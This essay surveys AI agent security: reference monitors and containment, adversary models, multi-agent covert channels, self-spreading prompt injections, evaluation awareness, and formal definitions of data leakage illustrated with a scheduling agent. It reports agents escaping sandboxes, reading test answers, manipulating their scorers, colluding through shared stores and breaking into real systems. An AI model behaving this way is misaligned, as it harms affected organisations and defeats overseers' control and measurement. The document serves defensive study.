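The standard way to build a secure system from parts that might fail is to make its security independent of whether those parts behave well. An operating system, for example, stops each program from reading another program's memory because any program could be hostile. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies this principle to the model inside an agent. It argues that security should rest on a small trusted computing base, the components that must work correctly for the system to be safe. These include the operating system, the sandbox, the written policy and a reference monitor, which checks every request against the policy before anything happens. The model is outside this base. The monitor blocks a forbidden request whether it comes from an attacker, an error or a misaligned goal, and the monitor itself must withstand attack by the model.

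Bhattarai and Vu, like Muruaga, put the decision in a gateway outside the model. The model can only propose actions from a fixed list of types, and the gateway contains no AI that injected text could manipulate. They claim only that this prevents forbidden actions and information flows. A user who is allowed to send email can still have the agent send something harmful.

Another advantage of written rules is that when engineers narrow the set of permitted actions, everything already blocked stays blocked, provided the monitor works. Retraining a model offers no such guarantee. There is also some evidence from real attacks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven attacks on agents and finds that every one broke the rule that sensitive information must not flow to untrusted places. It counts excess privilege as a cause in only about half. The researchers chose and classified the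 cases themselves, but by their classification, tighter permissions alone would not have stopped several of them.

The weak point is the policy. A monitor can enforce "no traffic to this address" exactly, but it can't enforce "do not share sensitive data" until somebody defines which data are sensitive, and for an agent that changes with each task. If a second model translates the user's request into a policy, the trusted base then includes that model's interpretation, which nobody can yet verify. For now, the principle works best for crude limits that engineers can state without knowing the task.

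### Four adversaries

Whether a limit is useful depends on whom it has to stop. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers by the access they have when they attack: outsiders who can only plant content, people who can write to the agent, and insiders who control some of its parts. Anthropic lists users, the model itself and outside attackers. Groups of agents need separate treatment because each member may look harmless on its own.

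| Adversary | What it knows | What it controls | Limits that answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless or malicious user | The task, and any data the user can already see | Instructions, approvals and often the agent's settings | File and network limits that only an administrator can change |
| Misbehaving model | Everything in its context, and whatever it can discover about its surroundings | Every action it requests and every word it writes | Credentials and unneeded files kept outside the sandbox; a monitor it cannot alter |
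| Outside attacker | Often the agent's design, from studying the same product | Web pages, documents, software packages or tool descriptions that the agent reads | Egress rules; few powerful tools within reach of untrusted text |
| Several agents passing information | Each agent's private data, and the background they share | Messages, shared files and the timing of their actions | No shared writable storage; fixed message formats; one boundary around the group |

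Users often loosen their controls. By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. A limit that users can remove does not protect against a careless user. A malicious user who is already allowed to read a file can copy it by hand, so in that case containment can only stop the agent from reaching further or working faster than the user could alone.

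Models have found ways around restrictions without any hostile purpose. Anthropic has seen Claude escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. The company says more capable models make fewer blunders but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. CoSAI lists a July 2026 case in which Claude Mythos 5 published a software package that stole credentials and ran on 15 systems within an hour. Withholding access is the most dependable limit here, since a model cannot leak a credential that never entered the sandbox.

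An outside attacker may never communicate directly with the agent. After the phishing exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt in an internal Slack discussion, and somebody noticed that some of the company's agents read Slack. The prompt had become a possible injection because agents could find it there. The team added a marker to the thread to detect whether an agent picked it up. An attacker who has taken over the cloud provider's systems has more access, and can read an agent's memory from beneath the sandbox, where no egress rule applies. Defending against this requires the hardware protection that Forough and colleagues survey.

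Groups of agents are the hardest case, because a permitted message can carry a second meaning. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) describes a hypothetical assistant on a user's device that can read health records and delegates a routine task to an agent in the cloud. If the assistant is compromised or colluding with the cloud agent, its choice of messages could reveal whether the records contain a particular diagnosis. An auditor could read every message and find exactly the mix expected from an honest assistant.

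Better authentication can even make such channels harder to find. Overseers sometimes test for collusion by posing as one of the parties, and Schroeder de Witt points out that this stops working once agents can verify each other's identity. The remaining option is to narrow the connection. To prevent misunderstandings, Reid and colleagues recommend that agents hand over work in fixed fields, such as a claim number, a date and an amount. These fields also limit hidden messages, much as a bare list of renewal months does.

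Separate sandboxes do not solve the problem if they share a service. In a 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents in runs that were supposed to be isolated communicated through a shared store of software packages. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that the agents could write to this store and that the store could make outside requests on their behalf.

### Is containment only coarse authorisation?

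A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that containment is just a form of authorisation, since a list of approved destinations is a list of permissions. Zhou and Zhang offer the best version of this view. They define access control as determining which effects an agent's work may produce, and they include sandboxing and information-flow control among its methods. By that definition, containment is a branch of access control.

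Containment overlaps with authentication and authorisation. Both approaches use least privilege, and both need somebody to write a sensible policy. After files left through an address on its list of approved destinations, Anthropic came to describe the list as a grant of capabilities. OpenAI's guide for companies starts from identity and authorisation, but it also tells them to work out an agent's "effective blast radius", the harm still possible once every control is in force. That is a measure of containment, and so is another that OpenAI adds, the worst outcome an agent can bring about before somebody else has to make a decision.

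Access control depends on who is asking, for whom, and whether the request belongs to the task. Containment depends on facts such as which files exist inside the sandbox, which addresses its traffic can reach and where a piece of data came from. Either can fail without the other. In the phishing exercise, the employee and the agent were both genuine and the user had asked for the action, so checks that correctly established identity and apparent intent would still have let the credentials out. A limit on what the agent could reach would have kept them in. In the gym-booking case, the missing control was authorisation.

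Access control also can't check how prices pass from a contract into the agent's summary, because this happens inside the model without a request. To control it, a system has to attach a restriction to the data and carry it over to whatever the agent writes. Zhou and Zhang would call this access control too. A company can adopt their vocabulary without weakening its security, as long as some of its rules still apply when the person asking is who they claim to be and the request looks reasonable.

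## The case that containment will not be enough

People who doubt that containment will be enough on its own see it as a way to gain time. They also want developers to change the goals agents are trained to pursue, so that fewer agents try to escape, and to limit the damage an agent can do if it escapes.

### Hardening against stronger agents

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the independent evaluator METR, told the news site Axios in September 2026 that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle" (Sabin, 2026, *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*). She and two other researchers had spent six days at OpenAI studying how its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. She argued that a company can harden its sandboxes now, but its agents will be much more capable in six months. If those agents have the same motives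 as the OpenAI agents, she said, they will look for whatever holes remain.

The argument therefore depends on motive as well as skill, and the investigation's findings about motive surprised Cotra. After the agents broke in and got the answers to a test, they kept coordinating and tried to understand and manipulate the system that would score them. Cotra compared them to students who steal an answer key and then go looking for the surveillance footage. A weak sandbox explains how the agents got the answers, but not why they carried on. She wants labs, researchers and governments to set minimum standards, enforced uniformly, so that models are no longer motivated to cheat. However, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the evidence, including one that had taken part in the break-in. They do not believe it deceived them, but they cannot confirm that.

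In a comment quoted on Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026), the security specialist Thomas Ptacek guessed that an open model from 2025 could have made the same escape with suitable hacking tools, and that people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had sounder sandboxes. If that is right, the incident is evidence of poor hardening, and a well-hardened sandbox might hold for much longer. Ptacek was writing in July, a month before OpenAI published its technical report. Ordinary products already seem inadequate. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain an agent with modern hacking skills.

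Defenders can also use stronger models to find holes first, as Mozilla has been doing for its Firefox browser with successive versions of Claude. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a Mozilla engineer as saying that each round left fewer and subtler bugs. Even so, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. Hardening worked, but the newer model still found many bugs that the previous one had missed. A company that checks its sandbox with an older model should expect the same, so it needs to test the sandbox with each new model before running that model inside it.

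### Agents that read each other's output

Matthew Green's argument in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* applies even if every sandbox holds. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Green argues that a worm among agents needs a text that hijacks an agent and an agent that will pass the text to the next one. OpenAI's separately sandboxed agents left each other instructions in their shared package store, and those instructions changed what the recipients did. In a passage that Willison reproduces, Green imagines people's personal agents in place of the training runs, and email, Slack or shared documents in place of the package store, and says the result has "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs".

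In the contract task, the supplier's hidden paragraph could include an instruction to repeat the paragraph in everything the agent writes. The agent would then send the paragraph to finance inside the permitted summary. A colleague's agent might read the summary and copy the paragraph into its own emails, without either agent leaving its sandbox.

Whether such a worm spreads depends on how many agents read each message and how easily the message hijacks them. Suppose *k* other agents read a hijacked agent's output, and each has a probability *p* of obeying the text and passing it on. Each hijacked agent then hijacks *k* × *p* others on average. The worm can grow if that number is above one, and otherwise tends to die out. If *p* is 1%, the worm can grow when more than 100 agents read each output. If *p* is 0.09%, the average injection success rate without a reviewer in Anthropic's July evaluation,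 it needs more than 1,100. Containment can lower *k* by restricting who receives an agent's output, and training can lower *p*. Either might be enough to keep *k* × *p* below one in a small company, but an agent that posts on a public website could have many thousands of readers.

Green cites evidence from OpenAI's alignment researchers that models will propagate self-replicating injections, but adds that nobody has yet seen one in the wild.

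### Changing the model

If motives matter, some models should cross a weak boundary less often than others. Anthropic has tested this in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering, so a model can become better at breaking in and less inclined to do it. This fits Cotra's argument, since she expected trouble from stronger agents only if their motives stayed the same. The comparison is good evidence that training can change how often models cross a boundary, but it does not show which part of the training made the difference.

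*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic evaluation of this kind. Siren gives a model a routine task in a weakened sandbox and puts something outside the sandbox that would help finish the task. It counts reaching outside separately from misbehaving there. Recent Claude models misbehave far less than earlier ones, but they still reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases. For a company that needs its agent to stay inside, the rate of reaching outside is the more relevant figure, and it is much higher than 3.1%.

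O'Rahilly and Kaviani also tested measures that need no retraining. They described the sandbox and its rules to the model, gave it tools to report weaknesses, and had an automatic reviewer check its actions. These measures reduced how often the model reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. If the starting rate were a fifth to a third, a 96% reduction would leave about 1%. If describing the rules is enough to stop an agent, it was probably unsure what it was allowed to do and had no strong wish to escape.

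Telling a model that its target is real does not always make it less likely to attack. In a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, with internet access on and safeguards off, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, but this did not lower the attack rate, according to its report *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

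Giving a model false information about its sandbox can make things worse. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes tests in which Claude was told in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. Claude did have access, and it broke into real companies' systems because it took them for part of the exercise. Describing the sandbox to the model therefore helps only if the operator knows how the sandbox is set up.

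### Suspicion of being tested

All these rates are harder to interpret because a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

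Anthropic also uses tools that read the model's internal states to look for awareness of being tested. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge found that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

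The effect could be large. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *s* of scenarios and never crosses the boundary in those. Its crossing rate in the remaining scenarios is then 3.1% ÷ (1 − *s*), which is 5.4% if *s* is 43% and 78% if *s* is 96%. These figures are only illustrative, because both values of *s* come from other tests and perfect behaviour under suspicion is an extreme assumption. But they show that when a model suspects a test in nearly every scenario, a low overall rate can be weak evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't.

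Suspicion could also raise the measured rate. A model that thinks it is in an exercise may overstep limits it would respect on real systems, as Claude did when its prompt described a simulation. If so, 3.1% would overestimate the rate in real use.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two relevant limitations: evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and models' propensities may change suddenly with scale. A good result for one model therefore may not carry over to its successor. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the recent incidents.

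### A low rate over many runs

Supporters of containment reply that a tendency is not a limit, because a model that usually stays inside will sometimes leave. If each run has an independent 3.1% chance of a crossing, the chance of at least one in 100 runs is:

1 − (1 − 0.031)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.957

The chance of at least one crossing is about 96%, with 3.1 crossings on average. That chance reaches one half after about 22 runs, compared with two runs at Mythos 5's rate of 39%. To keep the chance of any crossing below 1% over a million runs, the rate would have to be about one in a hundred million. A tester would need roughly 300 million runs without a crossing to show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low.

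Agents should cross boundaries far less often in ordinary work than in sandboxes with deliberate holes and something tempting outside. But even low rates have led to real break-ins. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six, about one in 23,500, in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems. Three organisations were affected.

Those six runs also give reason to doubt that crossings are independent, because four of them hit the same organisation. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that all four incidents occurred in misconfigured evaluations built by one partner, so crossings seem to cluster where the environment is faulty.

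Runs also share a model, so a situation that leads one copy to cross will probably lead others to cross. In an extreme case, the model might always cross in 3.1% of scenarios and never in the rest. A company that ran one randomly chosen scenario 100 times would then have only a 3.1% chance of any crossing, but if one run crossed, all 100 would. The average number of crossings would still be 3.1. Communication between agents can raise that average, because an agent that finds a gap can tell the others. Copies of a sandbox also share its flaws.

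Good motives also do not help an agent that misunderstands what it is doing. Willison writes that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on Claude Code that reportedly works 80% of the time. The agent unknowingly runs hostile code from a download, without ever obeying a malicious instruction. In a few runs Claude noticed the problem and tried to stop the program, but the automatic reviewer blocked the attempt. Rehberger still recommends a sandbox for unattended agents.

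### Limiting the harm

Neither a boundary nor a well-trained model brings the chance of a crossing to zero, so it also matters how much damage a crossing can do. The fall from 39% to 3.1% was nearly thirteenfold. If a company then gives its agents thirteen times as much work, it will have about as many crossings as before, and more harm if it also gives them wider access.

Schroeder de Witt reaches a similar conclusion by considering leaks. Reducing a channel's capacity limits how much agents can pass on, but capable agents can choose to pass on whatever does the most damage, so better monitoring and narrower channels need not reduce the harm in proportion. Schroeder de Witt proposes working instead on incentives, so that agents have no reason to coordinate against the customer, and on "epistemic engineering", which means shaping the shared knowledge that lets agents agree on what a signal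 means.

Both proposals are at an early stage. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that it is unclear what tools could govern shared knowledge, and that developers struggle to specify goals that reliably rule out harmful behaviour, especially when an agent must both complete a task and protect information. The note therefore also recommends designing systems to limit harm even where nobody can guarantee that information will stay confined.

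For the contract agent, some of these limits are familiar. The firm can keep backups that the agent's credentials cannot alter, so that it can undo a deletion, and it can require a second person to sign any renewal. These measures work even if the agent has already left its sandbox. Leaks are harder to limit because nobody can take information back. A firm can replace a leaked password in minutes and renegotiate a leaked price at the next renewal, but it cannot change a leaked medical diagnosis. For data like that, the firm has to decide whether the agent needs to see it at all.

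## What counts as a leak

An agent that emails a diagnosis to a stranger has plainly leaked it, but other cases are less clear. Suppose a patient has chemotherapy every Monday, and her agent can read her calendar and medical records. Her manager's agent asks for a one-hour meeting on Monday or Tuesday, and her agent offers Tuesday. The reply doesn't mention her health, but a manager who already suspected she was ill may now be more confident.

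The agent could also reveal the diagnosis by refusing to answer a question. If the manager's agent asks whether she has medical appointments on Mondays, her agent might say no if she has none, but decline to discuss her health if she has some. Its response time could reveal the diagnosis too. If the agent opens a treatment plan whenever the records contain one, it might take nine seconds to reply instead of two.

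Whether any of this is a leak depends on the definition, and researchers use at least five. To compare them with numbers, suppose the manager thinks beforehand that there is a 10% chance she is ill. If she is, her agent always offers Tuesday. If she isn't, it offers Monday unless she has another commitment, which happens one week in five.

### Looking for the secret itself

The simplest test is to search the output for the secret. Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in the Machine*, planted a fixed string *s* in an agent's emails or documents and told the agent to keep it private. They counted a leak if *s* appeared, character for character, in any message the attacker could see:

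s ⊆ aᵢ for some visible message aᵢ

Researchers planted a secret string and tested whether the agent would reveal it, because people and models often disagree about which real information is sensitive. In one experiment, the string was a four-digit password in a cloud storage file, and the attacker had hidden an instruction in an email. Two Llama models sent the attacker the password in 198 of 200 runs, and failed to send it in the other two only because they misused a tool. In a larger test, all ten agents revealed the secret under at least one of 14 kinds of attack.

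By this definition the patient's agent leaks nothing, because none of its replies contains her diagnosis. It would also leak nothing if it described her illness in different words from the record. Evertz and colleagues acknowledge that models paraphrase, and call their test a "conservative lower bound", since a system that can't protect a fixed string is unlikely to protect anything subtler. An agent that revealed three of the password's four digits would pass the test, although only ten possible passwords would remain. Passing is therefore only weak evidence that an agent is safe, even though failing is strong evidence of a leak.

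### Any dependence on the secret

Noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982, is much stricter. In their original version, as restated in Purdue University's lecture slides *Noninterference*, one group of users does not interfere with another if, after any sequence of commands, the second group sees exactly what it would have seen with the first group's commands deleted.

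For a deterministic program with a secret input *h*, a public input *l* and a visible output P(h, l), the usual version is:

P(h, l) = P(h′, l) for all secrets h and h′, and every l

Here *l* is the manager's request and *h* is the patient's record. If somebody replaced her record with a healthy person's, the reply would have to stay the same.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so two replies can differ even when the secret is the same. For a randomised model, the definition therefore compares probabilities:

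Pr[output = o | h, l] = Pr[output = o | h′, l] for all h and h′, every l and every possible output o

The patient's agent offers Tuesday with probability 1 if she is ill and 0.2 if she isn't, so the offer violates noninterference. The refusal violates it too, and so does the delay if the output includes the time of the reply.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove a form of noninterference for every program in a small language for writing agents, and a computer has checked the proof. They count only the final conversation and result as output, so a nine-second delay would not be a leak. Like most such guarantees, theirs also lets the secret affect whether a program finishes. But if a program fails to finish 2% of the time with one record and 4% with another, the two output distributions can differ by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. For programs that always finish,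 the distributions must be equal.

Nobody can detect a violation from one reply, because Tuesday is a valid answer for a healthy person. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) notes, for a related property, that testing a deterministic server takes a pair of runs that differ only in the input that should have no effect. With a randomised model, the tester needs repeated runs of each kind. A few would be enough to tell a 20% chance of Tuesday from a 100% chance, but telling 20% from 22% takes about 6,500 runs with each record, by the usual statistical standards.

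### Why useful programs have to release something

A password check violates noninterference because it has to respond differently to right and wrong guesses. Even a rejection rules out one candidate. Lampson's bill also violates it if the charge depends on the customer's data. The patient's agent could satisfy noninterference by ignoring her chemotherapy and offering Monday, but that would defeat the purpose of having an agent. It could also never offer a Monday, whatever her records contain, but then she would lose a usable day once her treatment ended.

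The usual way to make room for such work is declassification, a deliberate, approved release of information derived from secret data. If R(h) is the part of the secret that the owner agrees to release, the requirement becomes:

if R(h) = R(h′), then the outputs for h and h′ have the same distribution

*AgentSecBench* (2026) includes a similar idea, an "allowed leakage function", in its formal account of agent security. For the patient, R could be the list of her free hours. Her agent may then offer Tuesday, because anyone with the same free hours would get the same offer. The refusal and the delay are still leaks, because they distinguish her from a colleague with the same free hours who spends Mondays on a training course.

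Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, say the main concern is whether an attacker can use the release mechanism to extract more than the owner intended. Ruef, in *Scribe Notes*, summarises their four questions about any release: what information it covers, where in the program it happens, who releases and receives the information, and when. For example, the patient might allow her agent to release her free hours, through the scheduling tool only, to her manager, one week ahead. Ruef also lists non-occlusion, the principle that an approved release must not hide other leaks, so approval to share free hours does not excuse the leak through the delay.

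A requester may also be able to influence what an agent releases. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) discusses robust declassification, which forbids an untrusted party from affecting the content or timing of a release. The manager's agent affects the content whenever it chooses which hours to ask about. The patient's agent could prevent this by sending the same weekly list of free hours regardless of the request. Robust declassification is harder to check than noninterference because existing definitions compare four runs, pairing each of two secrets with each of two attacks.

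*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that it is hard to track precisely which information has flowed into a model's output, which is partly why agents need releases of this kind. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, limits each approval to one release. It ties the approval to the exact message, its recipient and the versions of the source data, so an agent cannot get a harmless draft approved and then send a different one. The design does not establish noninterference, and it cannot control what the recipient does after delivery.

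All these rules check that the agent releases only R. They do not determine whether R itself reveals too much. For example, the patient's free hours still hint at her treatment.

### Measuring the leak in bits

*Belief in Information Flow* describes a limit such as "at most k bits" per run as a middle way between forbidding all flow and allowing any amount through an approved release. The classic measure is mutual information:

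I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

X is the secret and Y is the output. H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) is the observer's uncertainty about X before seeing Y, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing it.

The manager starts with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the patient is ill. An offer of Monday removes all of it, since the patient's agent never offers Monday when she is ill. An offer of Tuesday raises the chance of illness to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 36%. On average 0.26 bits remain, so the choice of day leaks about 0.21 bits. The refusal and the delay each reveal whether the patient is ill, so each leaks the full 0.47 bits.

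A second measure, min-entropy leakage, depends on how well the observer can guess the secret in one try:

L = log₂( V(X|Y) ÷ V(X) )

V(X) is the chance of guessing correctly before seeing the output, and V(X|Y) is the average chance after seeing it. Before any reply, the manager's best guess is "not ill", which is right 90% of the time. After an offer of Tuesday, "not ill" is still the better guess, with a 64% chance of being right. The manager therefore makes the same guess whichever day the agent offers and is still right 90% of the time overall, so the leakage is zero. The refusal or the delay would raise the chance to 100% and leak log₂(1 ÷ 0.9), or 0.15 bits.

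The offer of Tuesday therefore leaks nothing by this measure, even though it more than triples the manager's estimate of the probability of illness. By contrast, when a password check responds to one guess at a random four-digit PIN, the response carries only about 0.0015 bits of mutual information. But it doubles the chance of then naming the PIN correctly, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, which is one bit of min-entropy leakage.

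Smith (2011), in *Quantifying information flow using min-entropy*, argues that mutual information does not give satisfactory security guarantees. Suppose one program reveals an entire 64-bit key one time in eight, at random, and otherwise reveals nothing, while another always reveals the key's first eight bits. Both leak 8 bits as measured by mutual information, but the first gives an attacker a one-in-eight chance of obtaining the key, whereas the second leaves 2⁵⁶ possible keys.

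One-try guessing suits keys and passwords, but the manager may care much more about spotting an illness than about confirming good health. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues study a more flexible measure, called g-leakage, in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*. It uses a gain function to set how much each guess is worth to the observer for each possible secret. Suppose correctly spotting an illness is worth 1 to the manager and correctly recognising good health 0.25. The manager's best expected gain rises from 0.225 before the reply to 0.28 after it, a leak of 0.32 bits.

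An agent's owner often doesn't know what an observer believes or wants. Alvim and colleagues give a bound that doesn't require this knowledge. It is calculated by finding the highest probability that each possible output can have under any secret, adding these probabilities, and taking the logarithm of the sum. For the scheduling reply, this is log₂(0.8 + 1), or about 0.85 bits. Whatever the manager's prior beliefs and gain function, one reply cannot increase the expected gain by more than a factor of 1.8.

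But how much a given factor matters depends on the starting chance. In an example from the same paper, a system holds random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users and reveals one of them. For an observer who wants the whole database, the chance of success rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still negligible. For an observer who wants any one user's password, it rises from one in 1,024 to certainty. Both chances rise by a factor of 1,024, so the leak measures 10 bits in each case. Alvim and colleagues therefore also measure leakage as the difference between the chances before and after, which is almost nothing for the first observer and about 0.999 for the second.

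### Questions that look harmless one at a time

The manager can ask for a meeting every week. Suppose the patient's other Monday commitments are independent from one week to the next, and her agent keeps offering Tuesday.

| Tuesday offers in a row | Manager's estimate that she is ill |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 74% |
| 3 | 93% |
| 4 | 99% |

A checker that looked at each request separately could approve every reply, because a single reply has a min-entropy leakage of zero. But two replies together leak about 0.10 bits, because two Tuesdays in a row make "ill" the better guess. Adding up the individual results would therefore understate the total.

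*SecureClaw* (2026) bounds this accumulation for a system that shows an agent summaries of secret data. For each read, it measures how far apart the summaries of two different secrets are, from 0 if nobody could tell them apart to 1 if anybody always could. Over *m* reads, the total contribution is at most:

min(1, Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₘ)

A separate term covers attackers who guess the system's internal handles. If each read has a gap of 0.01, this bound no longer guarantees anything after 100 reads. The scheduling reply has a gap of 0.8, so the bound reaches its maximum after two replies, when the true gap is 0.96. The bound can be much too pessimistic in other cases, but it does apply to the total.

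Garby and colleagues found a leak in CaMeL, a leading defence against prompt injection. Whether CaMeL's policy blocked an action could depend on a secret, so each run could leak up to one bit of that secret. Most information-flow systems tolerate a leak of that size. But a retry loop outside the part that CaMeL monitored could repeat the run without limit, leaking the whole secret one bit at a time. The guarantee for each run therefore protected the secret only if something else limited the number of runs.

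A limit on bits therefore has to apply to the secret across all sessions, and jointly to requesters who may share answers. Otherwise the manager and a colleague in human resources could each ask twice and combine the answers.

### Breaking the norms of a setting

None of these measures depends on who receives the information. The patient's oncologist and her manager would learn the same number of bits from the same sentence. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposes that privacy requires information to flow in ways appropriate to its setting. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) specifies a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information, and the condition under which it is shared, such as confidentiality. A flow violates privacy if it breaches the legitimate norms for that combination. The patient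 may share her diagnosis with her oncologist in confidence, but her agent may not pass it to her manager.

This theory conflicts with the simplest case for containment, since Nissenbaum writes that it "does not valorize information containment". An agent that withheld the diagnosis from the oncologist would leak nothing under the first three definitions, but it would fail the patient.

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) turns the theory into a rule for agents. The user's data consist of named fields, such as a phone number or a diagnosis. Each field is private or shareable depending on the task, the question and the user's privacy directive, for example "share information that can help with the task". When an outsider asks for a field, the agent should return its value if the field is shareable and nothing otherwise.

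In one system, a model chooses the data fields the task needs before the conversation starts. A second model then talks to the outsider and sees only those fields. In tests, outsiders misrepresented the situation to try to get private data. The share of that data protected by an ordinary agent built on Gemini Ultra fell from 94% to 45%, while the two-model system protected 97%.

For the meeting request, the first model would pass on the patient's free hours but not her diagnosis. The second model would offer Tuesday, which is not a leak under this rule. It would also refuse any medical question in the same way for everybody, since it has no medical records to consult. The original agent's refusal revealed the diagnosis only because it refused when there was something to hide. The delay should disappear too, because nothing would make the second model open a treatment plan. But Bagdasarian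 and colleagues test only one question and one answer, so they do not measure what the manager learns over several weeks.

Agents can reveal a lot by sharing when a person is free, even if they never say why the other hours are taken. In *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents with private calendars schedule meetings by exchanging messages. The main privacy score assumes each observer initially considers every slot on another agent's calendar equally likely to be free or busy, and adds up how far each observer's beliefs then move towards the truth. In games where moving any errand carried the same penalty, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 19.2 and Llama 4 Maverick 5.3, although both sent just over three messages per meeting. DeepSeek also scheduled more of its meetings, 90% against 77%, so some of the extra disclosure may have been useful. *CalBench* checks separately for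 leaks of the reasons for appointments, because agents need to share some availability but never need to share why a slot is taken.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) object in *Position* that AirGapAgent and similar work reduce contextual integrity to sharing as little data as possible. They argue that norms come from social settings such as health care and employment, and that a user's instructions for one task cannot replace them. They also reject the term "privacy leakage" for an inappropriate flow of information. Bagdasarian and colleagues had already accepted part of this objection, as they describe their directives as a simplification and leave a full analysis of norms to later work.

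The difference affects whether the Tuesday case counts as a leak. Nissenbaum discusses a shop that worked out which customers were pregnant from what they bought. The customers had given the shop their purchase data, but in Nissenbaum's view the norms about who may learn of a pregnancy still applied, and the possibility of such inferences could even justify tighter limits on the purchase data. By the same reasoning, the manager's inference from the calendar might breach the norms about medical information, although sharing free hours with a manager is normal. The theory helps people decide which questions to ask, but they would still have to argue about the answer.

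### Leaving by an unintended path

Under the fifth definition, a leak is any flow of data that the owner did not intend, whether or not the agent had permission for the action that caused it. The owner's intention covers what data flows, who receives it and by what route.

This test covers routes that the other tests often ignore. Kim and colleagues list tool outputs, logs and deliberate theft as ways medical data can escape from an agent. *MNC* (2026), a proposal for limiting messages between agents, adds the arguments that agents pass to tools and the entries they store in memory. If the patient's agent queries an outside calendar service with the note "avoid Mondays, chemotherapy", the service's operator learns her diagnosis. The manager still sees only an offer of Tuesday, and the agent had permission to use the service. A search for the secret string would catch the leak only if the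 tester was watching that connection.

Intention and norms can also conflict. A clinic that decides to sell its patients' records to an advertiser intends that flow, so it has not leaked anything by this definition, but it has breached the norms of medicine. The definition is also hard to apply in practice because owners rarely write out their intentions in full. The patient may have agreed to share her free hours without thinking about what others could infer from them.

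| Definition | Offering Tuesday | Refusing only when ill | Replying slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret string appears | No leak | No leak | No leak |
| Noninterference | Leak | Leak | Leak, if the output includes time |
| Mutual information | 0.21 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Min-entropy leakage | 0 bits | 0.15 bits | 0.15 bits |
| Norms, by Bagdasarian and colleagues' rule | No leak | No leak | Not covered |
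| Norms, by Nissenbaum's theory | Arguable | Probably a breach | Probably a breach |
| Unintended path | Depends on what she meant to share | Leak | Leak |

### The definition each position needs

Supporters of better permissions need a definition of a leak that a gateway can check when an agent makes a request. Norms come closest to providing one. Wei and Xiong's grants, for example, specify an action, the data and the recipient. A planted string is a useful way to test whether such a gateway works. But a rule that lets the manager see free hours will allow the fourth request just as it allowed the first, unless the gateway also keeps a running total.

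People who put containment first need the fifth definition to set the scope, because they want to cover logs, timing and tool calls as well as the approved reply. They can then demand noninterference for any channel that doesn't need the secret. Reply timing is one such channel, so software could hold every reply until ten seconds had passed. For channels that have to stay open, they need declassification and a limit in bits. The scheduling agent can't reduce its leakage to zero without becoming less useful, so somebody has to decide how much its replies may reveal and over what period.

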